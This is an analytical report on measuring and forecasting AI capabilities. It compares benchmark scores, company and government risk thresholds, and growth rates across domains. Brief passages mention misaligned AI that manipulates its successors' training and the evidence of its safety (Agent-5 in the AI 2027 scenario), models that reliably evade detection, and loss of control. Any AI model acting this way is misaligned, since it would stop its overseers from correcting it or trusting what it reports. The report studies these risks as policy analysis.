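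It is also unclear how much a market score measures forecasting ability, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the deadline. Dominus calculated that submitting this price unchanged would earn an index of 70.9. The superforecasters, who also saw the price, beat that score by 4.7 points, and Cassi beat it by 5.7. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 did no better than copying the price.

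The Institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the market price, hardly better than guessing, and 68.1 with it. Most of a typical market score therefore comes from the people who set the price. Cassi and the superforecasters added something of their own, but after allowing for the hundreds of entries tested at once, Dominus found no forecaster that had clearly beaten the market. The test is demanding because it uses the newer price from the day forecasts were due.

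Index scores from different dates aren't comparable. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* correctly gave the superforecasters' market score as 80.3. By August it was 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed. Market questions had become harder on average, and the index formula includes the average difficulty in everyone's score.

Betting provides some evidence outside the benchmarks. FutureSearch, whose system came fifth in the September Cup, bets on Kalshi, a prediction market, when its AI's forecast differs from the price. It made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio in about three months. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. These profits suggest that AI can find mispriced questions, but newspapers rarely report on people who lost money with similar tools.

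### Separating the model from the system around it

A forecasting bot consists of one or more language models and a scaffold that searches for news, asks for several forecasts and combines them. To compare the models alone, Metaculus runs its own bots with the same short prompt. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 came first of 65 with an average peer score of 11.3 when set to reason at length, compared with 4.6 at its standard setting. More reasoning helped in all eight pairs of bots that Metaculus compared.

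The choice of search tool seems to matter less. Metaculus gave the same model, DeepSeek-R1, eleven search setups and found that none was clearly best. Even the version without search was not clearly worse than the one using AskNews, a news service, though the margins of error were wide.

The rest of the scaffold is becoming more important. Metaculus' best simple bot came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but only 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Specialist companies now combine models from several developers and have them debate the answer. Mantic, a British start-up, also gives its system paywalled data. An estimate on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander, puts general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised systems.

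Companies can also test changes to a bot on past questions, using only information available at the time. For a question about a past election, a developer can choose a model trained before the election, whereas a person who knows the result can't forget it. The method fails if the model's training data or search results include any later information, so live questions are a better test.

Combining forecasts helps because some errors cancel out. In the spring contest, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams, which included weaker bots, scored worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1. The near-tie with professionals therefore applies to a selected team of specialised systems. Someone who asks a single chatbot for a probability will probably get a less accurate answer.

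### Conditional and causal questions

A conditional question asks how likely one event is if another happens, such as whether unemployment will rise if the central bank cuts interest rates. Leaders need answers to such questions to choose between policies. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year earlier and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. The Institute's researchers thought AI was still behind top superforecasters in 2026 and were preparing a new test.

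Cassi is confident in its conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*. Those sales are evidence of demand, not accuracy. Accuracy is slow to measure because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, a tester needs about 1,000 questions to get 100 scores.

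Even an accurate conditional forecast can lead to bad policy. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong. In a weak economy, the central bank cuts rates 80% of the time and unemployment rises 60% of the time. In a strong economy, both figures are 20%. Suppose the cuts have no effect on unemployment. The correct conditional forecast is a 52% chance of rising unemployment if the bank cuts rates and 28% if it doesn't. A leader could easily conclude that cuts raise unemployment, when both are just more likely in a weak economy.

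A forecaster can reduce this problem by making separate forecasts for weak and strong economies, and for other factors that influence both the decision and the result. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person but manageable for an AI. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out an important factor.

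History happens only once, so testers can't observe what a different decision would have led to. The Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure that decision's effect, then check an AI's causal forecasts against the results. The game is far simpler than a real economy, but these tests could show whether AI confuses cause with coincidence.

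### Long-range forecasts and events without precedent

Most of the evidence covers events a few weeks or months away. The questions in Metaculus' spring tournament, for example, were all settled between January and May. Skill at that range may not carry over to longer ones. A 2015 study described in the Hindustan Times found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead, so even the best people become less accurate further ahead. Astral Codex Ten mentions one study of 25-year forecasts, but it covers only humans.

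Events without precedent are even harder to forecast, because good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened before. AI progress may be an example, since both people and AI systems have repeatedly underestimated it. Benchmarks contain few clear tests of forecasting unprecedented events. On half of ForecastBench's market questions, the market price was already within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

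Average scores also hide large errors about rare disasters. If the true chance of an event is *p* and a forecaster answers *q*, the error adds (q − p)² to their expected Brier score. For example, confusing the 0.3% and 1.5% epidemic risks from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey would add 0.00014 to a forecaster's expected score. That is less than a hundredth of the gap the Institute measured between AI and superforecasters before that gap closed. Yet a government might prepare very differently for a risk five times as high.

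## Which categories do companies, governments and expert surveys use?

Hacking, biological weapons, politics and coding all have counterparts on the lists that AI companies and governments use, though coding appears there as AI research. Robotics and forecasting have almost no counterparts. Most of these lists also include the danger that people could lose control of an AI system, which the *AI 2027* dashboard leaves out.

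The lists differ partly because they serve different purposes. A company uses a category to decide when a model needs stronger protection, so it favours abilities it can test before release. Lawmakers want to prevent harm whatever its technical cause, so they tend to start from deaths or damage. Survey researchers need to cover every serious risk in words that hundreds of people will understand the same way. *AI 2027* could include any ability that matters to its plot, dangerous or not.

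### Which list includes what?

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published policies on severe AI risks, including Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The policies usually set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company says extra safeguards apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research.

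Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers hacking, AI research, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In April 2026, Flynn, King and Dragan added to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that the company now also tracks lower levels of ability in some domains, to spot less extreme risks sooner.

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025): CBRN weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic wrote a separate document for this law, while OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both the law and the EU code. The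 last row of the table is "dangerous capabilities", one of the 24 risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues.

| List | Hacking | Coding or AI research | Politics or manipulation | Biological weapons | Robotics | Forecasting | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* dashboard | Yes | Coding | Politics | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes | AI research | No | Yes | No | No | Related abilities under study |
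| Anthropic's policy | No | AI research | No | Yes | Mentioned only | No | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Yes | AI research | Manipulation | Yes | No | No | As part of AI research |
| EU code of practice | Yes | No | Manipulation | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's legal framework | Yes | As part of loss of control | Manipulation | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's SB 53 framework | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
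| "Dangerous capabilities" in the expert survey | Yes | AI research | Both | Yes | No | No | Related abilities |

None of the official lists includes coding for its own sake. Companies care about when AI can do research, which requires good coding but also other skills. Robotics appears only in Anthropic's policy, as one of several fields where very fast research could upset the global balance of power. Anthropic tests only AI research for now, because it is easier to assess and could speed up everything else. Forecasting is probably missing from the lists because good predictions don't directly harm anyone.

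Loss of control depends on a model's propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its capabilities, so it doesn't fit neatly on a list of capabilities. The EU code therefore asks companies to consider both.

A missing category doesn't always mean that a company thinks the risk is small. Hacking has no threshold in Anthropic's policy, but it appears in the company's SB 53 framework and in its June proposal for regulation (Anthropic, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the proposal's four categories as biological weapons, large-scale discovery of software flaws, loss of control and AI that automates its own research. Anthropic says that it wants its policy to focus on the most central measures and that it handles other legal requirements elsewhere.

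### How do the biology thresholds differ?

A model reaches OpenAI's lower biology threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Anthropic's if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain such weapons and use them.

The two companies' thresholds concern similar people. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example. But Anthropic's threshold also requires help with using the weapon and a serious potential for catastrophe. A model that helped only with production could therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Anthropic's.

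OpenAI compares a model's help with what a person could do using the tools of 2021. This fixed baseline prevents each new model from looking harmless because it adds only a little to the one before. It also means a model can count as dangerous even when it adds nothing to what older models already offer. Anthropic gives no baseline year for its lower threshold, but uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for its upper one.

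In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote that upper threshold, for new kinds of weapon, to match the danger it had in mind. The April version covered models that could "significantly help threat actors", such as expert-backed teams, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic itself acknowledged that many models already met this wording if read literally. Under the new wording (Anthropic, 2026), a model has to replace "the scarce human expertise" that limits the development of new weapons, so that a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs would no longer need one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.

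A model must do much more to meet the new wording, although the harm required is now lower, at least as bad as COVID-19. The change makes sense if the old wording was a mistake. But the company's statement in April that a model is "below the threshold" doesn't mean the same thing as its statement in June.

### Hacking and AI research

OpenAI defines two levels of hacking capability. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or invent and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

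Google DeepMind's September 2025 version has a single level, for a model that provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". This level is defined by how much harm would follow, whereas OpenAI's levels are defined by what a model can do. A test on a simulated network can provide direct evidence of a model's capabilities, but to judge the harm, a company also has to estimate how many attackers would use the model and how much damage they would do.

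Anthropic used to list hacking as an area of concern but put off setting a threshold for it. It dropped the category in February 2026 without having set one.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, its upper level, in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. As with biology, OpenAI adds safeguards when it can't rule out an ability.

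Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. The second is an observed or expected doubling in the rate of AI progress. The baseline is the fastest progress over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and that progress would speed up further if the trend continued. Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold in this second way.

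In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms normally each triple over some period, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such periods into one, so the gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold. An earlier version of the policy was ambiguous, and some readers thought it might mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would be much easier to reach.

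The formula for overall speed in *AI 2027* implies that, if computing power grows at its usual rate, overall progress doubles when the AI R&D progress multiplier reaches 3 (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). OpenBrain reaches that multiplier with Agent-2 in January 2027, two months before it has a superhuman coder. Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress therefore comes early in the story, although a company could meet it sooner by expecting the doubling rather than observing it.

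Google DeepMind has two levels for AI research. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes one of them as the point where models substantially accelerate AI progress beyond its historical pace. "Substantially" leaves the company more room for judgment than Anthropic's factor of two. In its legal framework, OpenAI treats self-improvement as part of loss of control and compares the model with people. Its middle tier covers a model that is "broadly equivalent to an expert human executing complex, sustained tasks" and can also reliably evade detection. A model could match an expert in this way long before it doubled the rate of progress.

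### Why did persuasion leave one list and join another?

OpenAI tracked persuasion until April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to track only capabilities that meet five criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* summarises the criteria as requiring a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion out of the framework and said the company would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

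Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, adding a threshold for models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts", causing severe harm. Flynn and colleagues explain that the threshold, which is still exploratory, builds on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people, and that the company will keep working on ways to measure the risk.

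OpenAI added manipulation back to its documents in May 2026, because the EU code requires companies to assess it. The company's legal framework has three levels each for hacking, CBRN weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that testing a model before release is a poor way to deal with influence campaigns, and that monitoring how people use it afterwards works better.

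This argument has some merit, because influence on an election also depends on reach, which a company can't test before release. But a company can monitor only what runs on its own servers, so nobody would be watching a persuasive model on a private laptop.

Neither company's category covers most of what *AI 2027* means by politics, which is manoeuvring inside institutions. The closest match is Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. It covers systems that have the opportunity to manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge their safety. Agent-5, an AI system in the *AI 2027* scenario, manipulates both.

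### How do laws use the categories?

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures. These laws give companies a shared definition of severe harm, but companies still have to decide which test results would indicate that a model could cause it.

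The wording of company policies also has legal force in California, where the state can fine a developer up to a million dollars for each violation of its own framework (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A company that makes a precise promise is therefore easier to penalise than one that promises to act "as appropriate". OpenAI (2026) keeps its legal framework separate from its Preparedness Framework, which remains the basis for its own practices and in places goes beyond what the law requires.

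Any fixed list can miss a new danger. Most of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already identified. The assessment covers what companies wrote, so some may do more in practice. To catch dangers missing from its list, the EU code calls for open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour as well as the listed abilities.

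### A proposal for common thresholds

Companies word their thresholds differently, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare them, and any company with stricter rules than its rivals risks falling behind. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola et al., July 2026) proposes that all companies share minimum thresholds, with each free to set stricter ones.

For misuse, the proposal starts from expected harm per year (attempts × chance of success × harm from a success). The harm to attribute to AI is the difference between a world with the model and one without it:

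added harm = exposure × (expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI)

Exposure depends on who can use the model. It equals 1 if the public can use the model through the company's servers, less if only approved customers can, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download it. Suppose criminals attempt some type of attack 1,000 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success, or $20 million in total. With AI they make 2,000 attempts and succeed 3% of the time, which raises the total to $60 million. The added harm is $40 million at an exposure of 1, but $4 million if access controls reduce exposure to 0.1.

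Anterola and colleagues apply this to hacking. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, and calculate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion. To bring the increase below $1 billion, the figure in SB 53, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level under public access.

These numbers are illustrative. The starting estimate could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the exposure values are the researchers' own guesses. SB 53 counts damage from a single incident, whereas most of the $68 billion comes from many small crimes such as phishing. The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders. But even if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from low-skill attacks, about $18 billion would remain, so the conclusion about public access doesn't depend on precise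 figures.

The proposed minimum threshold for hacking is much simpler. Extra safeguards would apply once a model completes The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, using no more than 100 million tokens. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would have met this threshold in April 2026.

The rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the result. But with the proposed type of interval, a single success is enough to meet this requirement, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in 10 attempts and a 79% chance in 30. Anterola and colleagues want evaluators to fix the number in advance, which at least stops a company from choosing it after seeing the results.

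Biological weapons are harder to fit into the method. AI helps mostly with information, but several stages of an attack also require physical work. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If AI doubled the chance of getting the planning right and the other stages stayed equally hard, the overall chance would double but could still be tiny. Expected harm would also double, which matters if a successful attack would do enormous harm. Researchers also have no agreed way to test how much AI helps with the last stages.

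Automated research could make any of the other risks worse and has no single route to harm, so Anterola and colleagues base its threshold on the rate of AI progress. An evaluator would choose a measure of progress, work out the normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks it. This approach fits all three companies' policies fairly well, but evaluators could disagree at each step. In METR's November assessment, for example, some analyses came out above Anthropic's factor of two and others below it.

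### How do expert surveys divide the risks?

Surveys can include risks that nobody knows how to test. Saeri and colleagues took their 24 risks from an earlier review that had sorted 1,725 documented risks from 74 lists. The 24 risks range from loss of privacy to environmental harm. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review, covers a similarly wide range, from biased algorithms to loss of control.

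The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The 272 experts did this over three rounds in late 2025. For each risk, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

"Dangerous capabilities" tied for the highest average severity. Experts gave it a 21.5% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as usual (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). The definition covers eight abilities an AI could have: deception, weapons development, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, hacking, AI development, awareness of its own situation, and spreading copies of itself. The 21.5% can't be split into a figure for each category in *AI 2027*, because an expert who worried only about hacking could give the same answer as one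 who worried a little about all eight.

The survey has a separate risk called "weapons and cyberattacks", for harm that people cause by using AI as a tool. "Dangerous capabilities" also covers misuse, along with accidents and misaligned systems. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong to both, so adding the two probabilities would count some disasters twice.

Broad categories like these help people prioritize risks but are less useful for checking forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on biological risks included a much narrower question, about a large epidemic in 2028. People will eventually know whether that happened, though they may disagree about whether AI was involved.

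## Do the categories advance together?

Models that score well on one coding, maths or knowledge benchmark usually score well on the others, and a single number per model accounts for most of the differences in their scores. However, we can infer little from this about hacking, and even less about robotics, biological weapons or politics. Where researchers can compare growth rates, some domains improve several times faster than others.

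Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers who raise it improve everything, so a single index could cover all the categories. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on each one to meet customers' demand for models that are good at many things. Each domain would then need its own measure.

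AI progress has sometimes been narrow and sometimes general. AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else, while early language models trained to predict the next word of web text overtook specialised systems at many language tasks. Benchmark scores would look much the same whether the categories shared a general ability or improved separately, so high correlations between scores can't show which is happening.

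### How do researchers extract a common factor?

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale every column to an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, so that no benchmark counts for more because of its units. Then they find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, which is called the first principal component. Factor analysis, a related method, is designed to leave out variation that is specific to one benchmark.

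Suppose there are three benchmarks and each pair has a correlation of 0.8. The total variance is 3, one for each benchmark. The best weights are equal, and the method requires their squares to add up to 1, so each weight is 1/√3. The weighted sum then has a variance of (3 + 6 × 0.8) / 3, or 2.6, which is 87% of the total. For *K* benchmarks that all correlate at *r*, the rule is:

share explained = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

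Even with no correlation, the share is 1/*K*, or a third in this example. A share of 50% is therefore modestly above this baseline for three benchmarks but far above it for thirty.

Now suppose the benchmarks are coding, maths and robotics. Coding and maths still correlate at 0.8, but robotics correlates at only 0.2 with each. The first component explains 86% of the variation in coding and in maths, but only 17% of the variation in robotics. It still explains 63% of the total variation, which could be mistaken for a strong general factor.

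### How much does one factor explain?

Three analyses from 2026 each found one dominant factor: Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?*, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. Epoch AI found a weaker one in a more varied set of tests.

| Analysis | Data | Variation explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% |
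| Zhu | 96 versions of models, 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards, models with at least 8 scores | About half |

Epoch AI's set includes tests of operating a computer and understanding videos, which may explain much of the difference. Epoch AI also estimated many missing scores from similar models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) warns that the factors researchers extract depend strongly on which systems and benchmarks they include, so these percentages could change with a different selection.

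The shares are also inflated because newer AI models are better at almost everything, so scores rise together over time, much as shoe size and reading ability both rise with age among schoolchildren. When Krakauer subtracted each benchmark's trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and the first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error on that drop includes zero. Both shares stayed above half, so something besides time evidently links the scores, at least on these benchmarks.

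Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released since September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The second figure is based on only four models. Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026 still has a dominant factor, so a collapse of the general factor is unlikely.

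### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts the single-factor idea to practical use. It gives each model one capability number, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. Epoch AI predicts a model's score with this formula:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a (C − D)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Two models can then be compared even if they were given different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

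A benchmark's slope determines how quickly its scores rise with general progress. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks in the index, have the same difficulty but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. Scores in two categories can therefore rise at very different speeds even if both depend on the same ability.

The single number predicts other results fairly well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested the method behind the index on 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The resulting scores explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified predicted the horizons worse than guessing their average, although both measure mostly software work. An index is usually the safer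 predictor because it averages out the quirks of single tests.

In a stricter check, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. For four benchmarks meant to resemble paid work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation. Three factors explained 81%, but the simple average did better under another family of statistical methods. A single index therefore captures most of what these benchmarks have in common, and researchers disagree mainly about the rest.

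### Which tasks fit badly?

The remainder partly reflects what each company trains for. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. In Epoch AI's analysis, the second component separated tasks that require a model to act over many steps from tests of vision and advanced maths. Its highest scorers were all Claude models, which is why the title includes "Claudiness". This component was only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

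Krakauer found a different division after removing the general factor. Competition maths correlated with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic correlated with writing code, while correlations between the two groups were mostly negative. Some negative correlations were unavoidable, because if five benchmarks have roughly equal weights, removing their common part forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25. Krakauer's average was −0.24. The grouping is therefore more informative than the negative correlations, though it comes from only 19 models.

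Abilities that the index doesn't test can't show up as bad fits. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says that the general index contains almost no hacking benchmarks, so Epoch AI had to add 34 sets of hacking results to build a separate index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a newer test, based on a complex board game, which suggests that AI struggles to learn from experience. A model could score much higher on the general index without getting much better at learning from experience.

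### Do all domains improve at the same rate?

Correlations can't show whether the categories advance at the same pace, because they ignore scale. If one benchmark score rises steadily from 10% to 20% while another rises from 10% to 90%, the two can correlate perfectly. Epoch AI's separate indices for maths, software and hacking can reveal a sudden jump in one domain but not a lasting difference in growth, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

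*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that every measure of AI ability has a version of this problem, because equal steps on a scale may not be equal steps in ability. Time horizons at least use the same unit, human working time, in every domain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks and used a separate method for Tesla's self-driving software. The table combines these results with later ones for hacking.

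| Domain and period | Source of the estimate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, 2019–2025 | METR | 6.4 months |
| Hacking, 2019–2026 | Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | 9.8 months |
| Software, since late 2024 | AISI, using METR's data | 4.2 months |
| Hacking, late 2024 to February 2026 | AISI | 4.7 months |
| Science questions, contest maths and coding, to 2025 | METR | 2 to 6 months |
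| Operating a computer by sight or through web pages, to 2025 | METR | Similar, from a much lower level |
| Self-driving, to 2025 | METR | About 20 months |

Hacking and software capabilities have grown at similar rates recently, partly because METR's "software" tasks include some cybersecurity. This similarity is new. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the hacking horizon was doubling every 8 months, and three months later it revised this to 4.7 months. Over two years, the first figure implies an 8-fold increase and the second a 34-fold one.

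The 40- to 100-fold gap between horizons for software and computer use equals five to seven doublings, or about two years of progress at one doubling every four months. On one of these benchmarks, the developers traced 75% of the failures they studied to inaccurate mouse clicks, so a single weak skill may account for some of the gap. If so, fixing that skill could close much of the gap quickly.

METR's comparison is rough. Several benchmarks had no measured human completion times, and for some benchmarks, METR had only an overall score and had to assume how steeply success falls with task length. On video questions, length hardly affected difficulty, so a time horizon was not a meaningful measure. The benchmarks are also a skewed sample, because researchers tend to build them in areas where they expect progress. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations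 in the United States, depend mainly on skills that these tests leave out. It expects horizons across all valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

### Software and physical tasks

Self-driving is the only physical task in METR's comparison and the slowest to improve. Its measure doubles in 20 months, while a software horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in the same period. The gap between them keeps widening, so it isn't a fixed delay.

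Household robots seem to be further behind. Understanding AI describes a set of challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson published in January 2026. The two he called "long horizon" were taking out the rubbish and frying an egg, which each take a person five minutes at most. Leading models could already complete software tasks that take people hours. Holson's challenges don't measure the longest tasks robots can complete, but the difference is too large to be explained by which tasks he chose.

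Software has an advantage because developers can run and score thousands of attempts cheaply and train a model on the results, which is much harder with real robots. Hardware matters too. Holson told Scientific American that touch sensors are far behind cameras, and that some companies are trying wrist-mounted cameras instead. One of them, Sunday Robotics, has completed a challenge he set earlier, rolling up matched socks.

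General ability carries over to robots to some extent, as GPT-6 Astra's narrow win over specialised policies in simulation suggests. But a smarter model can work out what a robot should do long before the robot can do it reliably. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) therefore assess speed, cost and adaptability as well as reliability, and warn that a robot may perform a task well in a demonstration but unreliably in deployment.

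### Why can the link between domains break?

A correlation between scores in different domains across past models partly reflects how developers built those models. For years, the main way to improve a language model was to train a larger one on more text, which raised scores in many domains together. If a developer trains a model heavily for one domain, the score there can rise while the others stay where they were.

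Scores will also keep rising together if every developer trains for every popular benchmark, even if no skill carries over from one domain to another. Epoch AI sees heavy spending on specialised training data as a sign that this may be happening, though such training could also generalise well. It suggests testing models on something unusual that they haven't trained for and checking whether the results follow the general factor. This is hard for outsiders to do because they don't know what the models have trained on.

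Links between domains have changed before. In Krakauer's data, after removal of the general factor, competition maths and advanced science had a correlation of 0.92 among models released up to March 2024, but only 0.13 among those from the next six months. Each group was tiny, so the exact numbers mean little. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) provides better evidence. Claude's software score stayed above its general score through most generations, but its weakness in maths may be disappearing, as the maths scores of the two most recent models in the comparison were within one point of their general scores.

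Developers can also deliberately limit a category, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027* when it removes data on biological weapons from Agent-3's training. Agent-3's coding ability would then be a poor guide to its knowledge of those weapons.

### Predicting one category from another

Even within the kinds of tests that indices cover, a model's score on one test only loosely predicts its score on another. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories, such as maths and coding. If we treat 0.68 as an ordinary correlation, the best guess for a model two standard deviations above average in coding is that it is 0.68 × 2, or 1.36, standard deviations above average in maths. The typical error is √(1 − 0.68²), or 0.73, so a 95% range runs from about average to 2.8 standard deviations above it. The correlation is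 likely to be even weaker among models released in the same few months, because age differences no longer help to separate them.

A general index is a better starting point than any single category. The forecaster can adjust it for the developer's record in the domain, such as Claude's strength in software. Robotics, politics and laboratory work have no comparable set of scores for estimating their link to the index, so the adjustment would be mostly guesswork. Even high scores on written virology tests didn't translate into success for novices in the laboratory.

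Predicting a date also requires an assumption about growth rates. If two domains double at the same rate, the forecaster can shift one trend by a fixed delay to predict the other, as with computer use and software, but if the rates differ, the delay changes every year. *AI 2027* assumes a similarly stable relationship when it projects hacking ability from research speed. So far, the similar doubling times for software and hacking support this assumption.

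Measuring each domain separately reduces the risk of wrongly inferring progress in one domain from progress in another. But progress in a domain can also depart from its own past trend, as Claude Mythos Preview's jump on Epoch AI's hacking index showed. Much of the jump came from tests of turning known flaws into working attacks and from tests on simulated networks, so to predict it, a forecaster would have needed to know which part of hacking was about to improve.

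## How well have forecasts in these categories held up?

Up to mid-2026, AI progressed more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted but faster than most other forecasters expected. Almost all the evidence comes from coding, hacking and general measures such as revenue, because forecasters made few checkable predictions about the other categories.

### The authors' own grading

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. For each numerical prediction, it estimates a pace multiplier, which is the actual rate of progress divided by the predicted rate. If an increase takes ten months in the scenario but twenty in reality, the multiplier is 0.5. The overall multiplier was about 0.65.

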